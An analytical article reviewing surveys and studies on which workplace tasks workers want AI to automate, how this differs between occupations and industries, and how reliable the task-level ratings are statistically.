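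Workers most often associated H5 tasks, which need continuous human involvement, with communication between people. AI experts also associated them with specialized knowledge. Several of the tasks workers least want automated involve dealing with people, such as contacting vendors, tracing a customer's baggage and discussing sketches with a client. But workers don't always want to keep tasks that involve contact with people. Court clerks gave a rating of 4.33 to automating the task of telling people when to appear in court, perhaps because it requires little more than passing on a date.

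### Tasks that feel pointless

Ghia and colleagues tested a more specific explanation, that workers want to get rid of tasks they consider pointless. They based their measure on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs," which even the people doing them regard as worthless. People can feel this way about one part of a job and not another. A nurse in the survey found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but saw less meaning in recording patients' information and vital signs.

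The 202 workers gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks. For each task, they rated their agreement with five statements:

- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
- It doesn't contribute to their organization's goals.
- They would be embarrassed to explain it to someone outside their field.
- They do it only for bureaucracy or appearances.

The answers tended to rise and fall together, so Ghia and colleagues combined them into a single score. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.39-point greater desire for automation on the five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48) and a 0.22-point lower rating of how much human involvement was necessary (0.13 to 0.30).

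Someone whose score for a task is one standard deviation above average would thus want automation 0.78 points more than someone whose score is one standard deviation below. Ghia and colleagues call pointlessness a strong predictor, but "moderate" seems fairer because individual opinions vary much more than this gap. In WORKBank, one worker's rating typically differs by about 1.1 points from what the task and the worker's background would predict.

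Workers seem to consider few of the tasks truly pointless. Preparing and reviewing legal documents, such as wills and contracts, is one example of a task with a high score. Ranjit and colleagues, who used the same five statements, report that lawyers' average for that task was 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is neutral. A "high" score is therefore high only compared with other tasks. Ghia and colleagues also stress that a task can feel pointless and still serve a purpose, such as keeping an organization accountable. They suggest that AI could preserve that purpose while people do something else.

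When workers imagined AI doing the more pointless tasks, they preferred it to be fast, simple, practical and decisive, and cared less about explanations. This may be because they mainly wanted to be rid of the tasks. It could cause problems when a task exists to provide accountability, since an auditor may need an explanation that the worker would skip.

### Do the differences lie in the tasks or in the workers?

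Ghia and colleagues propose using pointlessness to decide how much autonomy an AI agent should have in a task. That would work best if workers agreed about which tasks are pointless. But the researchers say their statistical model includes fixed effects for each task. Taken literally, this means the model compares workers who rated the same task and ignores differences between tasks. The 0.39 would then mean that a nurse who finds record-keeping more pointless than other nurses do is also keener for AI to take it over. That would help more with choosing software for that nurse than with deciding what to automate across the hospital.

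Shao and colleagues also used WORKBank to estimate how workers' desire for automation varies with their backgrounds and attitudes, allowing for differences between tasks. Workers with more than ten years' experience rated their desire for automation 0.23 points higher than those with one or two years. This is surprising if experienced workers have the most to lose, but they may also feel more secure or be more tired of the routine parts of the job.

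The link between attitudes to AI and desire for automation is less straightforward than Shao and colleagues suggest. They report that workers who strongly agreed that AI relieves people of tedious work scored 0.69 points higher on desire for automation than a reference group that was probably neutral, but workers who strongly disagreed also scored 0.44 points higher. People with firm opinions of either kind therefore seem to want more automation than people without one. The pattern for a statement labeled "AI suffering" is easier to interpret. Workers who strongly agreed scored 0.44 points below the reference group, while those who strongly disagreed were almost level with it.

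Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 possible uses of AI agents across nine areas of life, including travel, health, personal finance and work. Each person judged one randomly chosen use from each area. People wanted automation less if they expected it to reduce their personal fulfillment, which fits WORKBank's result for enjoyment. They wanted it more if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. Concern about privacy varied widely between areas but was not independently linked to how much people wanted automation.

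Respondents were less willing to automate professional tasks than tasks in travel or communication. Many wanted AI to do much of a task while they kept some oversight or the final decision, as WORKBank's workers often did. But only five of the 45 uses concerned the workplace, and the links with trust and fulfillment come from all nine areas combined. Those links may differ at work, where a person can lose more than the pleasure of doing the task.

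In WORKBank, workers who used language models at work every day rated their desire for automation only 0.08 points above the comparison group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Wheeler and colleagues asked whether workers had used AI for the particular task, which is probably a better guide than general use at work. Their measure still doesn't show that trying AI makes people want more automation, because people who already want AI to do a task are more likely to have tried it.

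### Is AI aimed at the tasks people enjoy?

Ranjit and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Ghia and colleagues. They find that workers associate the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom. They warn of "mass demoralization" if AI takes the meaning out of work.

They measured exposure with the AI Impact Index, which links AI patents to O\*NET tasks, and counted a task as exposed if it scored above the 75th percentile. They then compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones on 33 aspects of meaningful work. The ratings were GPT-4o's simulated ones. Seven aspects differed by at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale and passed a test of statistical significance:

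| What the task involves | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed tasks | Do real workers' ratings agree? |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas or creativity | +0.29 | No |
| Feeling happy and positive | +0.13 | Yes |
| Freedom in how to do it | +0.11 | Yes |
| Feeling socially supported | −0.11 | Yes |
| Building relationships | −0.15 | Yes |
| Awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 | Yes |
| Interaction in person | −0.23 | Yes |

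The largest positive difference, for creativity, therefore depends entirely on GPT-4o. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that the workers underestimated how novel their tasks were and that the model made finer distinctions. It is odd to favor the model's judgment over the workers' in a study of how workers experience their own work. The results for happiness and freedom have better support, but a difference of 0.11 to 0.13 points is very small. Ranjit and colleagues note that the gaps are often larger within particular sectors. For work as a whole, the evidence suggests that AI patents cover enjoyable tasks too, but it falls well short of showing that they focus on them.

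The two studies are compatible because Ghia and colleagues asked what workers would hand over, while Ranjit and colleagues examined which tasks developers' patents target. Inventors can patent layout software without asking art directors which parts of the job they like, so an art director who is eager to hand over her expense reports might still find that most of the new software is for layouts.

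A task also counts as exposed when software helps a worker do it. She may enjoy the work as much as before if the software gives her five rough layouts and she develops the best one, but she probably won't if her employer has her spend all day correcting finished layouts. The patent index counts both cases as exposure, so it can't show whether exposed tasks will become less enjoyable.

The two papers also don't provide independent evidence about workers, because they almost certainly describe the same people. Both used 202 workers and the same number of tasks, occupations and sectors, the workers' average age and gender split match to the decimal places reported, and the papers share two authors. Anything unusual about that group would affect both papers. Both also cover only the US, as do WORKBank and the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, and Ghia and colleagues caution that what feels pointless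 may vary between cultures and organizations.

Researchers could use the shared data for a more direct test by checking whether the workers wanted less automation of the tasks that score highest on the patent index. If they did, developers would be concentrating on work that people want to keep. If there were no relationship, the patents would resemble the startup investments in WORKBank, which appear to be unrelated to workers' wishes.

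## How do the judgements differ between sectors?

Workers in arts, design and media want far less automation than workers in computing, management or business. Workers in the information and technology industry report saving far more time with AI than those in other industries, and hospitality workers report saving the least. These two results are hard to compare because the first groups people by occupation and the second by their employer's industry. The first also measures whether workers want AI to do their tasks, while the second measures how much time it saves them.

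### What workers in different occupational groups want

In WORKBank, 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media have an average automation desire above 3, compared with 46.1% of all tasks. PPC Land's *Workers seek AI automation for low value repetitive tasks study finds*, a trade-press article about the study, gives the shares for three more occupational groups:

| Occupational group | Tasks with an average desire above 3 |
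|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 53.8% |
| Management | 51.1% |
| Business and financial operations | 48.4% |
| *All tasks in WORKBank* | *46.1%* |
| Arts, design and media | 17.1% |

Arts, design and media is the outlier, since the other three groups are within eight percentage points of the overall figure. Computing has the highest share of the four, but another group in WORKBank, such as office and administrative support, could have a higher share.

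These figures are shares of tasks, not of workers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mistakenly describes the overall figure as 46.1% of *workers* wanting AI to take over their tasks. A task can average 2.8, and so miss the cutoff, even if a third of the people who rated it want AI to do it "A lot." The arts figure therefore doesn't show that five in six arts workers oppose automation.

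The cutoff also makes the gap look larger than it is. If the task averages in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread as in WORKBank as a whole, the shares imply that a typical task averages about 2.4 in arts, design and media, 2.9 in WORKBank overall and 3.1 in computing. By this estimate, arts workers want automation about half a point less than workers in general. That is a clear difference, but their typical answer still lies between "Slightly" and "Moderately," so the 17.1% share does not mean that they reject automation almost entirely.

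Shao and colleagues' lists of the 20 tasks that workers most want automated and the 20 they least want automated show the same contrast. By official occupational group, the tasks divide as follows:

| Occupational group | Among the 20 most wanted | Among the 20 least wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 6 | 3 |
| Computer and mathematical | 6 | 2 |
| Business and financial operations | 5 | 2 |
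| Architecture and engineering | 1 | 2 |
| Management | 1 | 0 |
| Life, physical and social science | 1 | 0 |
| Education and library | 0 | 2 |
| Arts, design and media | 0 | 9 |

A group with many tasks in WORKBank has more chances to appear in either column, so these counts are not a ranking. Still, the arts stand out, with nine tasks in one column and none in the other. Office and administrative support appears at both ends because it includes payroll and data entry clerks, who would gladly give up record-keeping, as well as travel clerks, who want to keep dealing with passengers. An average for the whole group would hide this difference.

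Experts' ratings also vary within occupational groups. In the computer and mathematical group, experts put computer programmers mostly at H1 on the Human Agency Scale but information technology project managers mostly at H4.

Shao and colleagues quote three people to illustrate the opposition in the arts. One wanted AI to make work less repetitive and tedious, but added, "No content creation." Another said, "I would never use AI to like replace artists," and would use it mainly to manage projects. The third said, "I create my design by myself. For research, I use AI," but was describing the work of a "data architect," which sounds more like computing than the arts.

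All three would use AI for something, but they reject automating the creative step. Two of them describe a division of labor that would count as augmenting the larger job. Workers in the arts could therefore give automation a low desire score and still use AI a good deal. The quotations can't show how common these views are, since Shao and colleagues chose them as examples.

### What exposed tasks are like in each group

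Ranjit and colleagues describe the tasks most exposed to AI in each occupational group. Their sector results come from GPT-4o imitating workers, so they are weaker evidence of workers' views than WORKBank's results. The researchers acknowledge that in some sectors the model's ratings are more uniform and more optimistic than people's, which is a particular problem when comparing sectors.

The researchers report that exposed tasks score high on creativity, positive feelings and freedom in four groups: arts, architecture and engineering, computing, and science. Their examples include an art director working out a basic layout and an actuary building probability tables for natural disasters. In both cases, AI can now produce a first version for a person to refine.

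The caption to their chart of these scores lists community service and education instead of engineering and computing, and places office support, production and farming far lower. For positive feelings alone, Ranjit and colleagues name the arts, community service and health care. Only the arts appear in every list, so that result is the most reliable.

In community service, education and health care, the tasks less exposed to AI score high on emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building. Ranjit and colleagues also mention sales. Examples include counseling students whose academic and personal problems are connected, and presenting offers to buyers without damaging the relationship. Production, office support and computing score lowest.

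The high scores could simply mean that artists do creative work and teachers do social work. An art director's less exposed tasks may be just as creative as the exposed ones, and a teacher's exposed tasks may involve just as much contact with students as the rest. The scores therefore don't show that exposure to AI is concentrated in the more creative tasks in the arts or the less social tasks in education.

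Ranjit and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed tasks within each sector, using a statistical model that allowed the gap between them to vary by sector. The gaps were largely consistent across sectors, except for emotional awareness, contact in person, physical well-being and whether a task has visible results. Creativity, happiness and freedom were not exceptions, so AI patents don't seem to favor creative tasks more strongly in the arts than elsewhere. The arts probably stand out because more of their work is creative to begin with.

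Ranjit and colleagues also compared the AI systems that workers want with those that developers intend to build, again using GPT-4o to imitate both groups. Workers preferred tolerant systems over strict ones more than developers did, by 1.27 points on a five-point scale in community and social service, 1.07 in education and 0.76 in management. A teacher, for instance, may need software that accepts late coursework without a disproportionate penalty. Workers in farming and production preferred practical systems over imaginative ones more than developers did, by 1.33 and 1.09 points. The gap between workers and developers over whether a system should be straightforward or polite was largest in production, engineering and science, where vague answers can lead to wasted materials or flawed data.

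If people in these sectors would answer as GPT-4o did, both the kind and the amount of help they want differ by sector. A teacher and a plant operator could give the same rating for how much they want automation and still need very different software.

### Time saved, by industry

The clearest recent results by industry concern time savings. For *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults between June and August 2026, of whom 20,275 were working. They counted workers as saving time if they used AI for work at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week.

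| Industry | Workers who say AI saves them at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
| *All workers* | *33%* |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality or service | 20% |

The other industries fall between 22% and 37%. Outside information, finance and professional services, then, the differences between industries are fairly small.

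The share of workers who save time with AI may be low in an industry because few of them use it or because few of its users save time. Across all industries, 45% of workers use AI at least monthly and 33% save time, so about 73% of users save time. In information and technology, 74% of workers save time. If only 73% of users there did so, more than 100% of workers would have to be users. The industry must therefore have both a larger share of workers who use AI and a larger share of users who save time.

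Training may be one reason. Among AI users, 83% of those who received formal training from their employer save at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those who didn't. Workers who seek out training may already be keener on AI, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

AI can save time by automating a task or by augmenting it, so time savings alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. A bank employee could save an hour because AI writes a weekly report alone or because it helps her write the report faster. Either she or her employer could benefit from that hour. Where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66% of workers say their employer has expected more from them since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people use it. Heavy AI use in an industry could therefore lead to more output instead of more time for interesting work.

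Lazer and colleagues used a non-random online sample and weighted it to match the US population. People who answer online surveys may use AI more than others of the same age and education, so the percentages could be too high. Such a bias would be less likely to change the order of industries whose percentages are as far apart as those for technology and hospitality.

Health care also ranks low when researchers define it by occupation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a March 2026 Census Bureau survey of 6,277 employed adults, in which people in health care practice and support roles reported less AI use than people in other occupations. The hospital accountant from the start of this article would count as a health care worker in Lazer and colleagues' survey but not in the Census Bureau's comparison.

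Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) makes a much broader comparison, using an Ipsos survey of 1,533 US adults in the workforce. It found that 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, against 21% of blue-collar workers. Respondents also said how they expected AI to affect their own jobs, and the answers roughly matched the distinction between augmentation and automation. Among workers with a college degree, 46% expected AI to help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. One in ten workers earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high earners.

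These results suggest that workers in well-paid office jobs are the most likely to expect AI to augment their own work. But two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work *in general* worse, by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, and this view was about equally common at every level of education and income.

### What employers report and expect

Employers' answers are mostly about staff numbers, not tasks. Stanford HAI presents a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which about a third of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the next year and 43% expected little or no change.

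McKinsey breaks down its results by business function, a part of a company such as marketing or human resources. Depending on the function, between 12% and 22% of respondents reported that AI had reduced staff over the past year, and between 25% and 39% expected it to do so over the next year. The gap between these shares was especially wide in service operations, supply chains, marketing and sales, and software engineering.

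S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), which uses a November 2025 survey of companies, reports that employers have cut roles in areas including administration and office support, translation, manufacturing, production and customer service. New technical, software and digital jobs for managing AI partly offset the cuts.

In software work, McKinsey's survey respondents expect cuts, while S&P Global's survey finds new positions. Both could be right, since a company can hire people to run AI systems while employing fewer programmers. "Software" is too broad a category to show whether the total number of jobs goes up or down.

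Employers and employees can disagree about whether AI will raise or cut employment. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment at theirs by 0.5%. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment so far. A ranking of industries that used executives' answers for some and employees' answers for others could reflect this disagreement as much as any difference between the industries.

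None of these employer surveys separates automation from augmentation. The World Economic Forum's *Automation or augmentation?* (2023) does, but it analyzes what language models could do rather than surveying employers. It assigned 28.7% of software developers' tasks to automation, including analyzing data, and 43.2% to augmentation, including evaluating products. Financial services had the highest potential exposure to the two combined, and the media, entertainment and sports sector and information technology were also near the top. These estimates date from the first year of widespread chatbot use and are too old to show how tasks divide between automation and augmentation now.

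Job advertisements also indicate where employers are adopting AI. According to Stanford HAI, 13.2% of US job postings in the information industry mentioned AI skills in 2025, followed by 6.5% in professional, scientific and technical services and 5.3% in finance and insurance. These are the same three industries in which most workers save time, though finance ranks above professional services on that measure.

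The lowest share, 0.46%, was in waste management and administrative support services. This industry consists of employers such as cleaning contractors and temporary employment agencies, and is different from the occupational group for office and administrative support.

### The results side by side

| Who judged | What they judged | How sectors are defined | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
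| Workers (Shao and colleagues) | How much they want AI to do a task | Occupational group | Computing, of the four groups compared | Arts, design and media |
| GPT-4o imitating workers (Ranjit and colleagues) | How creative, enjoyable and free the exposed tasks are | Occupational group | Arts and science, in both text and caption | Office support, production, farming |
| GPT-4o imitating workers (Ranjit and colleagues) | How social the less exposed tasks are | Occupational group | Community service, education, health care | Production, office support, computing |
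| Workers (Lazer and colleagues) | Whether AI saves them an hour a week | Industry | Information and technology | Hospitality or service |
| Workers (Groundwork Collaborative) | Whether they use AI at work monthly | White-collar or blue-collar | White-collar | Blue-collar |
| Employers, surveyed by McKinsey (Stanford HAI) | Whether AI will reduce staff next year | Business function | Service operations, supply chains, marketing and sales, and software engineering had the largest increases over past cuts | None singled out |
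| Employers (S&P Global) | Which roles AI has affected | Type of role | Cuts in office support, translation, production and customer service | Additions in technical, software and digital roles |
| Analysts (World Economic Forum) | How far AI could automate or augment tasks | Industry | Financial services | None singled out, but physical roles were less automatable |

The sources agree most closely about computing. Computing workers are somewhat more willing than average to hand over tasks to AI, workers in the technology industry save the most time, and employers in the information industry advertise the most AI jobs. The sources also agree that AI matters less where people work mainly with their hands or face to face, as in hospitality and much of health care.

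Workers and employers both consider administrative work suitable for automation. Workers hope automation will give them time for better tasks, but employers have cut administrative roles.

In customer service, workers' preferences conflict with employers' decisions. Travel clerks gave some of the lowest ratings in WORKBank to having AI contact customers or trace their baggage, while the companies in S&P Global's survey had reduced customer service roles.

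The sharpest conflict is in the arts and media, where workers want the least automation but the World Economic Forum put the media industry near the top for exposure. In the JobBench tests described earlier, AI also scored higher on arts and media work than on any other group listed. S&P Global's list of roles that employers have cut includes translation, and US statistics group translators with artists and editors. Workers' low desire for automation therefore does not indicate that their sector is safe from it.

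The results for finance probably don't conflict, although they appear to. People in business and financial occupations want about as much automation as workers in general, while the finance industry ranks near the top for exposure and time saved. As with the hospital accountant, the occupational group and the industry cover different people, and the two results also measure different things.

### Does the mix of tasks explain the differences?

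Some sectors contain more of the work that people everywhere want to hand over. WORKBank provides good evidence for this. Keeping records or logs is among the tasks that emergency telecommunicators, data entry keyers, computer support specialists and petroleum engineers most want automated, with ratings from 4.25 to 4.67. These occupations belong to three different occupational groups.

Workers in several groups also want to keep the skilled core of their jobs. Database administrators gave a rating of 1.67 to automating the writing of database descriptions. Mechanical engineering technicians gave 1.75 to automating the interpretation of engineering drawings, and accountants gave the same rating to automating the examination of financial records. These ratings make editors' and graphic designers' answers look less unusual. The arts may score low partly because O\*NET lists mainly the skilled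 tasks in arts occupations and little of the paperwork.

The explanation has limits. Desktop publishers rated automating the conversion of files for print or the web at 4.50, while graphic designers rated automating the typing of information into a computer to create layouts at 1.67. Yet both tasks use software to get material into the right form, and neither sounds especially creative. The official classification also places desktop publishers in office and administrative support rather than the arts, so a task that workers would gladly automate is not counted among arts tasks.

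Each of these ratings comes from only a few people, and all are from the extremes of WORKBank. A fairer test would compare arts tasks with tasks in other sectors that workers rated as needing similar expertise, judgment and communication. If the gap almost disappeared, the mix of tasks would be enough to explain it. WORKBank has all the ratings needed for this comparison.

The mix of tasks is an even more natural explanation for the differences in time savings between industries. Lazer and colleagues asked about people's whole jobs, which can include physical work that a chatbot can't do, such as carrying plates or changing bed linen. WORKBank excludes such work by design, so its sector differences must have other causes.

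### Professional identity

Artists may resist automation because making things themselves is part of who they are. The quotations fit this idea, as do the low ratings for skilled core tasks in other professions. The same idea could also explain why graphic designers object to automating even the routine parts of a layout, if they see the whole layout as their own work.

Enjoyment alone can't explain the gap. Desire for automation is about half a point lower for arts tasks than for tasks in general, or roughly 0.85 standard deviations of the task averages. Enjoyment and desire for automation have a correlation of −0.28, so arts tasks would have to be about three standard deviations more enjoyable than average to produce this gap, which is practically impossible. Noise in the ratings has probably weakened the correlation, but even if the true correlation were twice as strong, a typical arts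 task would have to be more enjoyable than about 93% of all tasks.

Workers' sense of identity involves more than enjoying their work. The worker who would never use AI to replace artists seems to have had other people's jobs in mind, and may have objected out of loyalty to a profession or a belief about what art is. WORKBank's survey measures how close each task is to a worker's core skills, which reflects identity better than enjoyment does but doesn't capture that loyalty. To capture it, researchers would need to ask whether people object to AI doing the work at all, even when it is someone else's job.

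### Experience with AI

Workers who use AI are much more positive about it. Lazer and colleagues found that 51% of workers who use AI at least monthly think it is making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. Since so many workers in the technology industry use AI, their experience with it may make them keener on automation.

WORKBank gives this explanation little support. After allowing for other differences between workers, Shao and colleagues found that people who use language models for coding every day want no more automation than people who never do. People with some experience of language models and regular users both rated their desire for automation about 0.27 points lower than a reference group that had probably only heard of them. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that familiarity makes workers more enthusiastic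 about automation.

Using AI for editing is more clearly linked to the desire for automation. People who never use language models to edit text rated that desire 0.19 points lower than those who do so daily. Even if nobody in the arts used AI for editing and everyone else did so every day, this would account for only about a third of the half-point gap. However, Shao and colleagues' model also controls for attitudes to AI. If experience changes those attitudes, and through them what people want, the model understates the influence of experience.

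Experience with AI also varies widely within occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative US survey and found that in most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. People who do very similar work thus often differ in whether they use it. A sector's average experience may describe few of its workers, which makes it a weak explanation for what they want.

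By contrast, experience with AI explains a lot about time savings, almost by definition, because only people who use AI can save time with it. The industries where many people could use AI but don't are more interesting.

### Regulation

Rules on privacy, safety and professional responsibility could discourage the use of AI in health care, law and finance. None of these surveys measured regulation directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

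Finance is heavily regulated, yet more than half of workers in banking and finance save at least an hour a week with AI, about twice the share in health care. Regulation in general can't explain why health care lags. Particular rules, such as those protecting patients' records, might, but the Census Bureau's results don't fit that idea very well. EconoTimes reports that, after statistical adjustment, the largest difference in AI use between health care workers and others was in generating ideas, with administrative work second. A nurse can ask a chatbot for ideas about a training session without entering any patient data. Privacy rules would more plausibly limit administrative work, much of which involves records. However, health care employers may ban chatbots altogether to be safe, in which case regulation would affect harmless uses too.

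Workers don't seem to regard regulated tasks as off limits either. Compliance officers rated automating letters about licensing decisions and appeals at 4.25, and court clerks would gladly hand over telling people when to appear in court. Accountants' reluctance to automate the examination of financial records might reflect legal responsibility, but it might equally reflect pride in a skill or doubts about AI's accuracy. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask the same accountants about records subject to an official audit and records only managers will see.

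### Fear of job loss

Workers who feel threatened have a reason to oppose automation, and some groups feel more threatened than others. Lazer and colleagues found that 27% of workers aged 18 to 24 expect AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 64 and 9% of people who set strategy for their organization. A sector with many junior workers could therefore seem more hostile to AI than one with many managers, even if people at the same level felt the same way in both.

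Fear of job loss explains the arts gap even less well than enjoyment does. Its correlation with automation desire is −0.22, so arts tasks would have to be nearly four standard deviations more worrying than average to account for the whole gap. Even if the true correlation were twice as strong, a typical arts task would have to worry people more than about 97% of all tasks do. Fear could contribute to the gap alongside identity and the mix of tasks, but it can't be the main cause unless WORKBank's question about worry badly underestimates it.

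Office and administrative workers also fit this explanation poorly. Employers name their roles among those that AI has reduced, so they have good reason to be afraid, yet six of the 20 tasks that workers most want automated are theirs. WORKBank's survey ended in May 2025, six months before S&P Global's, so some clerks may have answered before cuts reached their employers. If a repeat of WORKBank's survey now found clerks much less willing to have AI handle their records, fear would be a more convincing explanation.

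## How much of a difference between sectors is real?

If Shao and colleagues repeated their survey with different workers, people in arts, design and media would very probably still want less automation than people in other occupational groups. The order of computing, management and business could easily change, because the ratings contain random error. Readers can estimate the size of that error from WORKBank's figures. Even a gap too large to be due to chance can come from the choice of cutoff, the mix of tasks or how the researchers found respondents.

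### How noisy is the average for one task?

Shao and colleagues fitted a model that divides the variation in automation desire into a part between tasks and a part within them. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, they estimated a variance of 0.066 between tasks and 1.254 within tasks. The second figure covers everything that makes two people rate the same task differently, including real disagreement and careless answers. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks, is therefore:

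0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

Knowing which task a worker rated hardly helps to predict the rating. By these figures, two workers' ratings typically differ by about 1.58 points when they rate the same task and about 1.62 when they rate different tasks. The correlation does confirm that the ratings carry a real signal about tasks, as Shao and colleagues conclude, but it is small rather than "small-to-moderate," as they describe it.

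Averaging a task's ratings partly cancels out individual differences, and it helps more when there are more ratings. Participants overall gave an average of about 4.2 ratings each. At that rate, WORKBank's 1,500 workers would have given about 6,300 ratings, or 7.4 for each of the 844 tasks. With eight ratings, slightly more than this estimate, the standard error of a task's average is √(1.254 ÷ 8), or about 0.40 points.

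The reliability of an average is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between tasks. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use averages should report this figure as well as the reliability of single ratings. It follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, where r is the intraclass correlation and k the number of ratings:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

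Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on judgments of how similar two words are. They collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs, twice over, and compared the two sets of averages. Working from only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how well averages of up to 13 ratings would agree. For WORKBank, it gives these results:

| Ratings per task | Standard error of the average | Reliability |
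|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 76 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

With eight ratings per task, about 70% of the variation in task averages comes from which workers happened to answer. WORKBank would need about 76 ratings per task to reach a reliability of 0.80. In the original version of the word-similarity data, 13 ratings were enough for a reliability of 0.95, because people agree much more about how similar words are than about what they want AI to do.

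Raters also agree more when they judge tasks that aren't their own. For *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), four people coded the content of 200 task statements, and their average had a reliability of 0.788, which implies about 0.48 for a single coder. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), nine language models rated exposure to AI, and differences between the things rated accounted for 75% of the variation. That figure includes any bias the models share, so some of their agreement could be shared error. WORKBank's low figure doesn't make it a bad survey, because workers who do the same task may want different things.

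The noise limits what anyone can conclude about single tasks. If two tasks have eight ratings each, their averages must differ by about 1.1 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance also tends to exaggerate extreme averages, such as the 5.00 that tax preparers gave to automating the scheduling of appointments. A standard correction keeps only the reliable share of the difference between that score and the average for all tasks, which is about 2.9. The corrected best guess is about 3.2 if three people rated the task and about 3.5 if eight did. Tax preparers probably do want this task automated more than most workers want theirs automated, but much less strongly than 5.00 would imply.

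Noise also weakens correlations. *Execution and Evaluation* explains that even a perfect measure could correlate only about 0.89 (the square root of 0.788) with its four-coder average. The equivalent ceiling for WORKBank's task averages is about 0.54. The correlation of 0.17 between workers' desire and experts' ratings of AI's capability is therefore probably too low, and correcting for noise in both measures raises it to roughly 0.37. So workers' wishes and AI's abilities may be more closely related than the four zones suggest.

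### Does the check on 238 tasks settle the matter?

Shao and colleagues anticipated the objection about noise. They checked the four zones using 238 tasks chosen for strong agreement and averages far from the middle. The intraclass correlation for these tasks was 0.405, eight times the original figure, and the zone shares hardly changed.

The higher correlation is much less reassuring than it looks, because Shao and colleagues selected tasks whose average ratings were far apart and whose raters agreed closely with one another. Both properties raise an intraclass correlation.

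Selection alone could raise the intraclass correlation. Suppose eight people rate each of 844 tasks, the ratings follow a bell-shaped distribution, and the tasks don't differ at all, so the true correlation is zero. If we keep only tasks that are in both the half with the most extreme averages and the half with the least disagreement, setting each "half" at 53% so that 238 tasks remain, the correlation among them is about 0.19. If the true value is 0.05, as in WORKBank, the same selection gives about 0.28. With five ratings per task instead of eight, it gives about 0.41, which is almost exactly what Shao and colleagues found.

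Their actual cutoffs may have been stricter or looser than these, so the close match is partly luck. But such a selection from the full dataset should produce a figure of roughly 0.4, so the result adds little evidence that the ratings are reliable.

The zone shares were also likely to stay stable, because the selection removes tasks near the middle and keeps tasks on both sides, leaving the balance between high and low desire about the same. The capability ratings come from different people and shouldn't be much affected. Even a random draw of 238 tasks would typically shift a zone's share by two or three percentage points, about as much as this selection did.

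A better check would be to randomly split the workers who rated each task into two groups, use the first group's answers to pick the clearest tasks, and calculate the correlation from the second group's answers. The WORKBank data have been public since July 2025, so anyone could do this.

### Why sector averages are more reliable than task averages

A sector average in WORKBank combines dozens of tasks and hundreds of ratings, so much of the noise cancels out. For a fixed number of ratings, spreading them over more tasks makes the sector average more precise but the estimate for each task less so. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe a similar choice in rating the output of AI models. In their simulations, adding items helped most when the aim was to match the majority's verdict, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters per item, often more than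 ten. WORKBank is therefore better for comparing occupational groups than for listing the tasks workers most and least want automated.

For the published shares, a reader can do a rough test by hand. If a share p comes from n tasks, its standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

WORKBank includes at least seven arts occupations, with about eight tasks each, so the group probably has around 70 tasks. Twelve tasks out of 70 would also give the reported 17.1%. With 70 tasks, the standard error would be 4.5 percentage points. The gap between the arts (17.1%) and all tasks (46.1%) is 29 points, more than six times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

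The differences among the other three groups could be due to chance. If each group had 100 tasks, the standard error would be about 5 points for each share and about 7 points for the difference between two shares. Computing leads management by 2.7 points, and management leads business by the same amount. Even with a generous 200 tasks per group, the 5.4-point difference between computing and business would be only about one standard error. Computing's 7.7-point lead over the average for all tasks is more suggestive, but it could also be due to chance. These figures don't support the claim that computing workers want more automation than managers do.

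### Four ratings from one person

The test above treats tasks as independent, but they aren't, because a WORKBank worker rated about four tasks, all from one occupation. One editor who dislikes AI can therefore lower the average ratings of four tasks.

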